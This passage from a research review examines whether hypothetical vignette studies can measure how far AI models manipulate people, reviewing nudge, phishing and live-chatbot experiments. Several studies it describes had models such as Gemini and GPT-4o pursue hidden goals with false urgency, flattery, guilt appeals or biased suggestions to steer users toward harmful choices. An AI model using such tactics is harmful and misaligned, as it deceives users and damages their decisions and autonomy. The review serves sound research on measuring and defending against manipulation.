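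The same reasoning applies to differences between groups. If D stands for being over 40, then β₃ is the error in the estimated difference between older and younger people. Fitzgerald's example is a study that used hypothetical gambles and found physicians less averse to financial risk than students. Even if hypothetical gambles give the right answer on average, they might overstate students' caution and understate physicians'. A vignette study meant to identify the people most susceptible to manipulation depends on group differences of this kind.

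### Experiments that vary both the influence and the stakes

Estimating β₃ properly requires an experiment that varies both the influence attempt and the stakes. Few such experiments have public data. Fitzgerald reanalysed three of them in a 2024 discussion paper, and the table gives the estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

| What participants did | Influence | Level bias | Effect bias |
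|---|---|---|---|
| Shared five euros with a stranger | Framing the choice as giving instead of taking | +9.3 points (2.6) | −9.5 points (5.2) |
| Decided whether to buy yogurt | Shopping in virtual reality | +18.2 points (4) | +4.9 points (8) |
| Guessed a number from 0 to 100 | Seeing an arbitrary number first | +6.0 (2.3) | +0.02 per point of the number seen (0.07) |

In the first experiment, by Ceccato and colleagues (2018), some participants found the money in their own envelope and could give it away, while others found it in the stranger's envelope and could take it. Participants left the stranger about nine percentage points more of the money when it was imaginary. But the effect of the "give" framing was lower with imaginary money, by slightly more than nine points.

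Fang and colleagues (2021) tested whether a virtual supermarket makes hypothetical yogurt shopping more realistic. Participants were 18 percentage points more likely to choose a yogurt when they didn't have to pay for it. The estimated effect of virtual reality differed between hypothetical and paid choices by less than a third of that amount.

Enke and colleagues (2023) studied anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. They built each participant's anchor from a birth year and a phone number, asked whether the true answer was higher or lower than the anchor, and then asked for an exact figure. Guesses were about six points higher when participants weren't paid for accuracy, but the anchor shifted guesses by nearly the same amount whether or not they were paid.

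These estimates are too imprecise to fully support Fitzgerald's conclusion that level bias is a misleading guide to effect bias, although the two have opposite signs in the first experiment. None of the three effect biases differs significantly from zero at the 5 per cent level. The standard errors imply a 95 per cent range of about −20 to +1 points for the bias in the framing effect and −11 to +21 for the bias in the virtual reality effect. In the yogurt experiment, the level bias and the effect bias also do not differ significantly from each other.

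The anchoring result looks more precise than it is because it is stated per one-point change in the anchor. For a 50-point change, the range is about −6 to +8 points on a 100-point scale. Participants also all answered the hypothetical question before the paid one, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the difference between their answers.

The three experiments establish that level biases are large enough to detect in samples of this size and that effect biases generally are not. In the money-sharing experiment, the standard error for the effect bias is twice that for the level bias, so estimating the effect bias as precisely as the level bias would take about four times as many participants. Fitzgerald rightly warns against treating a statistically insignificant bias as negligible, but the three experiments also do not show that large effect biases are common.

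Anchoring is the closest of the three to manipulation, since a seller can exploit it by mentioning a high price first. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) compared many anchoring studies and found no significant difference between those with real stakes and those without. This is mildly reassuring, but Fitzgerald points out that researchers choose whether to use real stakes. If economists mostly pay their participants and psychologists mostly don't, the comparison is also between economics students and psychology students.

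The most worrying example is a vaccination study by Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2024), which Fitzgerald's discussion paper describes briefly. People who said they wanted a vaccine were much more likely to get one, so by the usual test the survey answers were informative. But a donation-based incentive reduced people's stated willingness to be vaccinated while increasing actual vaccinations, and both effects were statistically significant. Anyone who relied on the survey would have dropped an incentive that worked. Researchers who made the same error with a manipulative tactic would conclude that a harmful message puts people off when it actually influences them.

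### Nudges on paper and in the field

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented, such as a new default option, that is meant to steer people without forbidding anything or changing the costs much. Nudges are attempts at influence, so they are a better comparison for manipulation than yogurt prices. Researchers often test them with hypothetical choices. In a 2018 review of the field, a third of the studies were hypothetical, and 21 per cent of the papers relied on hypothetical results alone.

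In *Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change*, Gandhi, Kiyawat and colleagues (2025) tested how well hypothetical scenarios estimate real behaviour change. They wrote scenarios to imitate each of five recent field studies of nudges. Their poster, *Hypothetically Nudging*, lists the real behaviours: stopping for a doughnut (and how much people would pay for one), choosing the healthier cookie, choosing a delayed investment, setting a lower temperature, and signing up for a carpool.

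For each field study, they wrote scenarios in four styles, which were either simple or complex and either generic or specific. A simple scenario fitted on one screen, while a complex one ran over many screens with images and personalised details. A generic scenario mentioned "donuts", while a specific one named the brand and location from the field study. This made 20 experiments across the five field studies, with 16,114 participants in total.

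The scenarios nearly always got the direction of the nudge's effect right, but their estimates of its size varied so widely that Gandhi and colleagues called them unreliable inputs to policy work such as cost-benefit analysis. An earlier draft, *Prospects for using hypothetical nudges to approximate real behavior change*, adds that none of the four styles reliably reduced the error. Elaborate application documents did not help in the German study either.

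The researchers became less critical of hypothetical scenarios between versions. The poster called them "misleading, noisy measures of real behavior change" and described them as a cheap but unreliable tool. *Prospects* put more weight on the scenarios' accuracy about the direction of effects and reported that they did best when the real effect was extremely small. The published article refers to the "promising value of hypotheticals" and calls for work on calibrating them, which means correcting their estimates using cases in which real behaviour was also measured.

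Across the three versions, the evidence changed much less than the tone. All three describe 20 experiments, and the total sample grew by only 43 people, from 16,071. The assessment in the poster depends mainly on whether the scenarios reproduced the size of an effect, while the more favourable one in the article is based on their reproducing its direction. Both assessments are fair, since direction is enough for some uses but not others.

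Even the scenarios' success at predicting direction is less impressive than it looks, because the 20 experiments share five field studies and so had only five real results to match. Readers can also often guess which way a nudge is meant to push them. If most of the five field nudges worked as their designers hoped, someone who assumed that nudges work would have done about as well as the scenarios. Scenarios predictably do best with tiny effects, because a scenario that readers barely respond to will look accurate when the real nudge barely works, as with the weakest Swiss formats.

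The poster also reports that people in the scenarios exaggerated how often they would engage in the behaviour, most of all in the control conditions, where there was no nudge. If hypothetical answers inflate the rate of the behaviour by a larger factor in the control group than in the nudged group, they will understate the nudge's effect as a ratio, even where they overstate it in percentage points.

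Gandhi and colleagues compared new survey participants with people from older field studies, so the gap they measured covers more than Fitzgerald's β₃. It includes differences in who took part, when and where, as well as the survey's lack of real stakes. That makes the errors harder to explain, but it also makes the study more useful for judging vignettes, because a researcher who relies on a vignette faces all of those differences together.

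### Influences that a described choice leaves out

Real choices also depend on habit, which people may not think of when they imagine choosing. Herziger and Hoelzl (2017), in *Underestimated Habits*, asked participants to choose between healthy and unhealthy meals in one study and groceries in another. All participants entered a raffle for food vouchers. In the real condition, their choices determined which voucher they would receive if they won, while in the hypothetical condition their choices did not affect the prize.

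People who habitually bought healthy food made more healthy choices in both conditions, but the relationship was considerably stronger when the choice was real. Herziger and Hoelzl suggest that hypothetical settings misrepresent the cues that trigger habits. In Fitzgerald's terms, this is another interaction, with habit in place of the influence attempt. Participants already had their habits, so the result shows how well habit predicts choices, but not that changing a habit would change them. Even the real choice was between vouchers and was made well away from any shop or restaurant. If missing cues explain the difference, hypothetical choices may understate the link between habit and everyday choices by more than the study found.

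People who consult an AI assistant every day may get into the habit of accepting its recommendations. Readers of the vignette about the budgeting service have a moment to consider one recommendation from an assistant they have never used. If the pattern for food holds here, the vignette would understate the difference between regular users and newcomers. This matters because an assistant has the most chances to manipulate regular users.

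### From nudges to manipulation

Fitzgerald's main point is arithmetic, so it applies unchanged to manipulation. Scenarios probably also give unreliable estimates of the size of manipulation's effects. Hausman observes in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that nudges work through the same mental mechanisms that cause people to deliberate badly. Manipulative tactics often exploit those mechanisms too. If scenarios can't measure how much a well-meant default changes behaviour, there is little reason to expect them to do better with a sales trick that relies on the same inertia.

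Hypothetical choices' good record of predicting the direction of a nudge's effect is less likely to carry over to manipulation. Most nudges are mild, many are in plain sight, and they tend to encourage things people already approve of, such as saving or eating well. A reader who wants to give a respectable answer will therefore usually lean the way the nudge does. With manipulation, the respectable answer is that one would not fall for it. Readers who want to give that answer may report that flattery or pressure would make them less likely to buy, even if it would make them more likely to.

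Describing a manipulative tactic can also change it. In *Nudges for people who think*, Szollosi, Wang-Ly and Newell (2025) argue that a nudge's success depends on how closely people's understanding of the situation matches that of the choice's designers. A false deadline works because the user thinks the price is about to double and the company knows it isn't. If vignette readers are told that the deadline is false, they know what the company knows and aren't deceived. If they aren't told, they may believe the claim, but they lose nothing by missing the deadline. Flattery has a similar problem, since complimenting an imaginary user's skill with money doesn't compliment the reader. The earlier comparison of real and hypothetical yogurt purchases avoided this problem because a yogurt is the same product whether or not anyone has to pay for it.

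The sales talk in the e-book experiment also had a much larger effect than the nudges for which hypothetical estimates have been most accurate. Its effect was 34 percentage points, while those nudges had almost no real effect.

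## Can people foresee how they will respond to hidden influence?

When a vignette describes a covert tactic, such as the false deadline, it reveals something that the real target never sees. People may also misjudge how they respond to influence, even when nobody has told them what to look for. Both problems can make people seem harder to manipulate than they are, although research on nudges suggests that imagined reactions can also be stronger than real ones.

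### The disclosure problem

Suppose the budgeting vignette states that the company selling the service secretly pays the assistant to recommend it. Suppose also that 10 per cent of real users subscribe after a neutral recommendation and 22 per cent after a secretly sponsored pitch, but that only 8 per cent would subscribe if they knew about the payment. The secretly sponsored pitch raises subscriptions by 12 percentage points. Because the vignette's readers know about the payment, their answers would show a fall of 2 points, even if every reader predicted their own behaviour perfectly.

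Let Y(t, k) be the percentage who subscribe, where t is 1 if the assistant uses the tactic and k is 1 if the person knows about it. The researcher wants the first of these quantities, but a vignette that reveals the tactic measures the second:

Effect of the hidden tactic = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

Effect of the revealed tactic = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

The error is Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0), the effect of knowing about the influence. It is separate from hypothetical bias, so making the reader pay real money would not remove it.

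Researchers could instead show readers what the assistant wrote without labelling the tactic. This works reasonably well for flattery, which is visible in the text, but less well for concealment, such as hidden sponsorship. If the sponsorship doesn't change the assistant's wording, the sponsored and unsponsored versions are identical and readers can't respond to them differently. If it makes the assistant describe the sponsor's service more warmly, researchers can show the warmer wording, but they have to know in advance what a sponsored assistant would write.

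Readers of a vignette that doesn't label the tactic also have clues that users lack. They read a short passage followed by a question about it, which invites them to look for a trick. In many factorial surveys, they read several versions in a row, making the tactic even easier to spot.

Real users can miss a tactic even when they notice its effects on the text. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), people wrote film reviews with a system that offered biased suggestions. Writers whose opinion matched the bias did not notice it until the researchers told them. One writer noticed that the suggestions were mostly negative but assumed that the system knew the film was bad. A vignette that mentions the bias tells readers something these writers learned only after the study.

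### Believing that other people are the gullible ones

Even if a vignette did not reveal the hidden influence, its results would depend on how well people can predict their own responses. Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, trained students to distinguish advertisements featuring a genuine expert from those featuring a fake one, such as a model posing as a stockbroker. In one experiment, some students read that everyone is vulnerable to deceptive advertising. Others rated a deceptive advertisement and then learned that if they had found it even somewhat convincing, it had fooled them. This demonstration produced the strongest resistance, while students who had only read the warning still tended to think that such advertisements worked better on other people.

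This suggests that people accept a general warning about manipulation without applying it to themselves. But the study measured how persuasive the students found advertisements, not what they bought, and students who had just learned from the researchers that they had been fooled had an obvious reason to rate the next advertisement harshly.

In communication research, the third-person effect is the belief that media influence others more than oneself. In their meta-analysis *The Third-Person Effect*, Paul, Salwen and Dupagne (2000) combined 121 estimates from 32 studies and found an average effect of r = 0.50, which is large by the usual standards of social science. Most such studies measure only opinions about influence, not the influence itself, so they can't show whether people underestimate the effect on themselves, exaggerate the effect on others, or are right that they are harder to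 persuade than average, as some of them must be.

*The Hidden Impact of Conspiracy Theories* (Douglas and Sutton, 2008) tested whether students could tell how much conspiracy theories had changed their opinions. One group rated how far they and their classmates agreed with statements about the death of Princess Diana. A second group read conspiracy theories about her death first, then gave the same ratings and estimated what they and their classmates would have thought before reading. Comparing the two groups showed how much the material had changed opinions. The students estimated the change in their classmates fairly accurately but underestimated the change in themselves.

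The study covered only one topic, and its participants were students looking back at an influence instead of predicting one. Still, if people judge others more accurately than themselves, vignette researchers might do better to ask "Would most people subscribe?" than "Would you subscribe?"

The best-known failure of prediction goes against that suggestion, because people were wrong about others too. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale, an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks, which were fake. In the first published version (1963), 26 of 40 participants continued to the highest level, 450 volts. *Obedience to Authority* (1974) recounts that Milgram later described the procedure to 110 psychiatrists, students and other adults and asked what they would do. None expected to go beyond 300 volts. Psychiatrists who predicted other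 people's behaviour thought that only about one person in a thousand would give the highest shock.

Later research has made the size of this gap less certain. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) analysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of 23 variations, participants who fully believed the shocks were painful gave lower shocks on average than those who had doubts. The people making predictions were imagining real shocks, so the sceptics in the laboratory made the forecasts look worse than they were. Milgram's experimenter also applied pressure openly, so the gap shows that people underestimate pressure they know about, but provides little direct evidence about hidden influence.

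A more recent experiment showed a gap of similar size with a less extreme request. In *To Defy or Not to Defy*, Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012) asked students to write a message urging others to join a clearly unethical study. Participants could comply, refuse or report the experimenter to a research committee. When the researchers described the situation to 138 other students, 3.6 per cent said they would comply and 64.5 per cent said they would report the experimenter. Of the 149 who actually faced the request, 76.5 per cent complied and 9.4 per cent reported the experimenter. Few people want to describe themselves as obedient, so social desirability probably accounts for some of the difference.

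### Expecting to mind more than one does

In these cases people underestimated how much influence would change their behavior, but they may overestimate how much it would affect their feelings. *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings* (Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder, 2021) compared the loss of autonomy that people expect from a nudge with the loss that people report after being nudged.

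All three of their studies used the same small decision, whether to spend five extra minutes, unpaid, on a longer version of a questionnaire. In the nudged version, the longer option was already ticked. Some participants made the choice, while others saw a picture of the question and imagined making it. Both groups then rated statements about the choice from 1 to 5, such as that it was an expression of themselves.

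In the first study, 451 participants considered a hypothetical choice. Expected autonomy was slightly lower with the nudge (3.80) than without it (3.96), but the difference was not statistically significant. In the second, 454 participants actually made the choice. The nudge, a ticked box, raised the share choosing the longer version from 45 to 61 per cent, and those who had faced it felt no less autonomous than those who had not.

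The third study had 1,322 participants and tested both imagined and real choices, with and without an explanation of the nudge. Among those who only imagined the choice, average expected autonomy was 3.90 without a nudge, 3.78 with an unexplained nudge and 3.69 with an explained one. Only the explained nudge differed significantly from no nudge. Among those who actually chose, neither nudge made a detectable difference to autonomy.

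The disclosure problem also affects how people predict their feelings. People expected to mind the influence when it was described and explained to them, while a ticked box on its own had no clear effect on their expectations. A vignette study that used the explained version would have concluded that the nudge harms people's sense of autonomy, but participants did not report this harm in practice.

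The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it first appears. In the third study the nudge did not work. Among participants who made a real choice, 43.4 per cent picked the longer version without the nudge and 49.5 per cent with it, a difference that chance could explain. If the nudge didn't affect their choices, they had little reason to resent it. The unexplained nudge did work among participants who remembered the ticked box, and their autonomy ratings showed the same pattern, but selecting people by what they remembered weakens the protection that random assignment gives. Wachner and colleagues also analysed the imagined and real choices separately and did not test whether the nudge's effect differed between them. Fitzgerald's method requires that interaction test, because a significant effect in one group and none in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ.

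Reported autonomy is a doubtful measure of manipulation because someone an assistant has covertly steered may still feel free, and process harm does not depend on the victim feeling it. The studies show that no single correction will fix vignette answers. Readers who have just learned about a tactic may expect to resist and resent it, and so understate their compliance and overstate their resentment.

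### Phishing

Phishing emails impersonate a trusted sender to make people click a link or reveal a password. They are probably the closest well-tested analogue to a manipulative assistant, because they depend on deception and often add urgency or false authority. Researchers and employers can also send harmless imitations and record who clicks, which gives them a benchmark of actual behaviour that few other forms of manipulation have.

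Parsons, McCormac and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of telling participants what a study is about in *Phishing for the Truth*. They asked 117 participants to play an office worker and deal with 50 emails, some of them fraudulent. Only half the participants, chosen at random, knew that the study was about phishing. Those who knew handled the fraudulent emails significantly better and took longer over their decisions, even though the researchers had not pointed out any suspicious emails. Telling participants that a vignette study is about AI manipulation could likewise make them better at spotting it than they would be in ordinary use.

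Other studies have compared what people say about themselves with what they later do. Halevi, Lewis and Memon (2013), in *Phishing, Personality Traits and Facebook*, asked students how vulnerable they thought they were and then sent them a fake prize email. The students' estimates did not correlate with whether they fell for it. Because the sample was small, the study could have missed a weak correlation, but probably not a strong one.

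*Dissecting Spear Phishing Emails for Older vs Young Adults* (Oliveira, Rocha and colleagues, 2017) reports a longer test. For 21 days, 158 people received simulated phishing emails at home without knowing that these were part of the study, and 43 per cent clicked on at least one. Each email used a recognised persuasion tactic. Younger adults were most susceptible to scarcity, the tactic behind the false midnight deadline, and older adults to reciprocation, where the sender appears to offer a favour first. Older women were the most susceptible group and also showed the largest gap between how susceptible they said they were and how they behaved, so self-reports were least reliable for the people who most needed protection.

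Role-play seems better at comparing messages than at identifying vulnerable people. In *The Phishing Email Suspicion Test* (2021), Hakim, Ebner and colleagues asked participants to rate how suspicious emails seemed. Emails that had fooled more people in the field aroused less suspicion in the laboratory. The researchers inferred each email's effectiveness from these ratings, so participants didn't have to predict their own behavior. A vignette study of AI tactics could likewise ask readers how trustworthy a pitch seems instead of whether they would give in to it.

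The analogy to phishing has limits. An email is either genuine or fraudulent, and a person who spots the fraud has little reason to click. But a user who notices an assistant exaggerating the merits of a $240 budgeting service still has to decide how much of its advice to keep, because what it said about the rest of the budget may be sound.

### Does noticing manipulation protect against it?

Experiments with live assistants suggest that recognising manipulation and resisting it are separate outcomes, although they do not show how closely the two are connected. A vignette that reveals a tactic may therefore not give a clear lower limit on the tactic's effect, as it would if noticing the tactic always defeated it.

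In *AI Watchdog*, 150 participants used a partly scripted chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. At ten points the chatbot used a manipulative tactic, such as flattery, an invented personal memory or favouritism towards one hotel, and participants then made a related decision. They could flag any message they thought was manipulative. Some received a briefing about the tactics beforehand, and others received warnings from an animated dog during the chat. The table shows the average results for the five groups of 30.

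| Protection | Manipulative messages flagged | Steered decisions that followed the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning that users could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning significantly reduced compliance, but it did not lead people to flag noticeably more messages. Overall, 80 per cent of participants flagged nothing. In one decision, the chatbot praised the more expensive and lower-rated of two hotels. Half of the unprotected group chose it, compared with 13 per cent of those who received the dismissible warning.

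Participants may have noticed messages they didn't flag, since they had a task to finish and gained nothing by flagging. When asked afterwards how present manipulative tactics had been, every group averaged between 3 and 4 on a seven-point scale, which suggests that at least some participants suspected something.

The averages also do not prove that recognising manipulation failed to help people resist it. Participants flagged 14 per cent of the messages in which the chatbot claimed human experiences, the highest figure for any tactic, yet followed its suggestion 73.3 per cent of the time. The same average would result if they had refused the suggestion after every flagged message and followed it after about 85 per cent of the others. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare decisions that followed flagged and unflagged messages. *AI Watchdog* cites a shopping experiment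 by Werner and colleagues (2024) that comes closer to settling it. People who correctly identified that an assistant was steering them still often chose the promoted product, though some of them may have wanted it anyway.

Compliance was also hypothetical in one respect. Nobody stayed at the hotel or paid for it.

A larger experiment found that detailed warnings greatly reduced the influence of a manipulative chatbot. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. About half used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displayed a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative, and from then on it tagged manipulative replies. Users could open a tagged reply to see the tactic, how it might be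 affecting them and what hidden aim it might serve.

Participants rated the truth of a relevant statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Without the warnings, their ratings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the view that the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points with the warnings. After allowing for differences between topics, the warnings reduced the shift by 12.1 points (95 per cent confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

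This is close to a direct measurement of the disclosure problem. The two groups spoke to the same chatbot, and one knew what it was doing. If vignette readers reacted to a labelled tactic as the warned group did, a vignette would miss nearly four fifths of the change in belief. The comparison is approximate, because vignette readers know about the tactic from the start and aren't in a conversation. Smith and colleagues also had no group that talked to an honest chatbot, so some of the 15.3 points may have come from simply discussing the subject. People who have just learned that a chatbot was manipulating them may also be reluctant to admit that it changed their minds.

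The warnings changed opinions of the chatbot more than plans to follow it. Agreement that it had good intentions fell by 0.84 standard deviations, from 5.02 to 3.51 on a seven-point scale, while the intention to act on its advice fell by 0.52. The study did not measure whether anyone followed the advice. In the warned group, 40.5 per cent of people's messages showed no resistance and only 4.6 per cent challenged the chatbot's motives, but these figures include messages sent before the first warning.

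DISARM's labels came from the chatbot's own plans, which ordinary users and regulators would not see. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately. Readers of an unlabelled vignette are unlikely to do better, so two people who read the same transcript may not be responding to the same tactic.

### Influence that survives a warning

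Experiments with biased writing assistants show that a warning does not always help. In these studies, a language model suggests how to continue a user's sentence, as email software does, but its suggestions favour one side of an argument. Whether this is manipulation depends on the definition, but it fits well if manipulation means hidden influence.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest received suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model, which the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against social media. People who received suggestions in favour of social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that it was good, and suggestions against it had a similar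 effect in the other direction.

The assistant also affected the beliefs people reported in a later survey. Thirty-five per cent of those who wrote alone said that social media was good for society, compared with 45 per cent of those whose assistant favoured it. The effects of the two assistants were small, at 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations. Laziness explains some of the change in the posts, since people who wrote quickly were more affected, but those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences still showed a clear effect.

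Most participants noticed little. When the assistant shared their opinion, only 10 per cent disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable. When it opposed their opinion, 30 per cent did. About 34 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second thought that it had influenced their argument. The division into groups is imperfect, because Jakesch and colleagues asked people afterwards what they had originally thought, and the assistant had already slightly affected their answers. Even so, most people could not correctly judge the assistant's influence a few minutes after the event, and answering a vignette question such as "Would this assistant change your mind?" would require the same judgment.

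A follow-up by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) tested whether warnings help. It involved two experiments with 2,582 participants in total, according to Dolan (2026) in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, biased suggestions about standardised testing moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions moved even among the roughly 30 per cent of users who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

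In the second experiment, the researchers had measured participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they did not have to rely on participants to remember them. They warned some participants about the bias before they began writing and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the change in opinion.

This result seems to contradict DISARM's, perhaps because the two warnings were quite different. The writers were told only that the tool was biased, whereas DISARM marked particular sentences as people read them and explained their purpose. Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that warnings may have to appear alongside the biased text to work. The *AI Watchdog* results fit that suggestion, because the dismissible warning during the chat reduced compliance more than either briefing, but the study was too small to establish that timing made the difference. The tasks also differed,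 and people may guard against advice more readily than against help with their own sentences.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a plausible reason why a general warning would fail. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. A writer who finds each suggestion reasonable doesn't feel steered, and can't evaluate arguments the assistant never showed. Knowing exactly what the AI changed may not be enough either. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote about politics with and without AI. They objected to many of the ways AI distorted how they and their opinions came across, yet they preferred the AI-assisted text even when they knew about the distortions.

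The error that disclosure causes in vignette studies therefore varies. A vignette that describes DISARM's chatbot might miss most of the chatbot's effect, because knowing about its tactics protected people. Disclosure might cause little error in a vignette about a biased writing assistant, since knowing about the bias did not protect users. But readers would still have to predict a change of mind that most real users did not notice.

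## What happens when people talk to a manipulative AI in an experiment?

In a live-interaction experiment, researchers can record people's opinions before and after a conversation with an AI and then give them a chance to act, so participants don't have to predict a change of mind or notice it afterwards. In several recent experiments, models instructed to mislead or steer people changed many participants' beliefs. The effects on behaviour were usually smaller or were not measured, and it is often unclear how much of the change came from manipulation rather than from talking to a persuasive partner.

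### How the Google DeepMind studies worked

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in total. Each study covered one of three subjects (public policy, finance or health) in one of three countries (the UK, the US or India). The studies used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model.

Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they rated a proposal, such as a national minimum wage in India. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000, or a local equivalent, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they said which of two nutritional supplements they preferred.

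The researchers then randomly divided participants into three groups:

- One group talked to a model with a hidden goal, such as winning support for the proposal, and instructions to pursue it with manipulative cues. The cues included appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency.
- Another group talked to a model that had a hidden goal but no instruction to use these cues. The researchers told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.
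- The control group had no conversation. They turned over a set of cards whose arguments favoured one side.

Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards everyone gave their view again and received two requests. One was to sign a petition anonymously or speak to a financial or health adviser, which cost no money. The other involved bonus pay. Policy participants could donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaigning group. Finance participants could invest an extra $1 in the strategy they had just chosen, and health participants could give up some of their bonus for a few days' supply of their preferred supplement.

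Akbulut and colleagues measured belief change in two ways. People who started on the opposite side from the model or the cards counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Everyone else counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end, for example from 60 to 80.

The tables below give the results as odds ratios, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In finance, 153 people in the card group flipped and 282 did not, odds of 0.54. With the manipulative model, 327 flipped and 175 did not, odds of 1.87. The odds ratio is 1.87 divided by 0.54, or about 3.44. A ratio of 1 would mean the odds were the same in both groups.

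| Belief | Rate with cards | Model told to manipulate | Model with only a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) |
| Policy, flipped | 31% | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) |
| Finance, flipped | 35% | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
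| Health, flipped | 46% | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |

In policy and finance, both models changed beliefs more than the cards did. In health, the manipulative model reversed more people's beliefs than the cards did, but the model with only a hidden goal strengthened fewer people's beliefs than the cards.

| Behaviour | Rate with cards | Model told to manipulate | Model with only a hidden goal |
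|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, signed petition | 34% | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) |
| Policy, donated | 12% | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Finance, asked for an adviser | 17% | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) |
| Finance, invested bonus | 52% | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
| Health, asked for an adviser | 20% | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
| Health, paid for supplement | 10% | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

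Only two of the six behaviours, signing the petition and investing the bonus, were significantly more common after a conversation than after the cards. Some of the other effects may have been too small to detect. The odds ratio for donating is close to the one for signing, but so few people donated that the estimate is less precise.

The gap between belief and behaviour is clearest in finance. With the manipulative model, the share of people who switched their preferred fund rose from 35 to 65 per cent, but the share who invested their bonus rose only from 52 to 62 per cent. These measures also count different things, because participants could invest the bonus only in the strategy they had settled on, whether or not the model had argued for it. A conversation that only made people more confident in their own choice would also have increased investment.

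Indian participants were more likely than the others to make commitments in policy and health, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. This comparison combines the card group with the two model groups, so it shows that overall rates of behaviour differed but not whether Indian participants were more or less susceptible to AI.

### Do manipulative tactics add anything?

The instruction to manipulate changed the model's responses much more than it changed participants' beliefs or behaviour. In the policy studies, 30.3 per cent of the manipulative model's responses contained at least one manipulative cue, compared with 8.8 per cent for the model with only a hidden goal (both rates more than doubled when another language model played the participant). Yet participants who talked to the two models differed significantly on only three of the twelve outcomes in the tables, all of them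 beliefs about finance or health. There was no significant difference in any behaviour, or in any outcome in the policy studies, the only studies where the researchers counted cues.

The cues may still have had an effect, because the two groups' experiences overlapped. Suppose each participant received five responses, and each response independently had the chances above of containing a cue. About 84 per cent of people talking to the manipulative model would have seen at least one cue, compared with 37 per cent of those talking to the other model. Even if seeing a cue made someone 10 percentage points more likely to sign the petition, the groups would differ by only about 5 points. The actual difference was 1.6 points, with a 95 per cent range of roughly −2.4 to +5.5.

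The counts are also uncertain because a language model identified the cues. It labelled 95 per cent of clear cases correctly but matched people's labels on only 57 per cent of a harder set.

Some cues may backfire. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position if it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to if it maligned other groups. But the researchers did not randomly assign individual cues, and a model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting.

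Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, also found that a list of tactics added little. Their 233 participants considered either three purchases or three emotional problems. For each, they read a request from an imaginary user, rated four options, discussed them with a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One option suited the user and the others were harmful, such as a product with a low initial price and expensive subscription fees.

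Two versions of the model had a hidden goal of promoting a particular harmful option, and one of them also had a list of established psychological tactics. In finance, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4 per cent of cases without the list and 59.6 per cent with it. For emotional problems, the figures were 42.3 and 41.5 per cent. The list may have made the model's motives easier to notice. In the finance groups, 28.9 per cent of people who talked to the version with the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13.2 per cent of those who talked to the other version, but the difference is only about six people.

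The version without the list could still invent its own manipulative tactics, and it received participants' personality scores and instructions to consider their vulnerabilities. The experiment therefore shows that a model can manipulate people without being given a list of tactics, but not that it can do so without using any.

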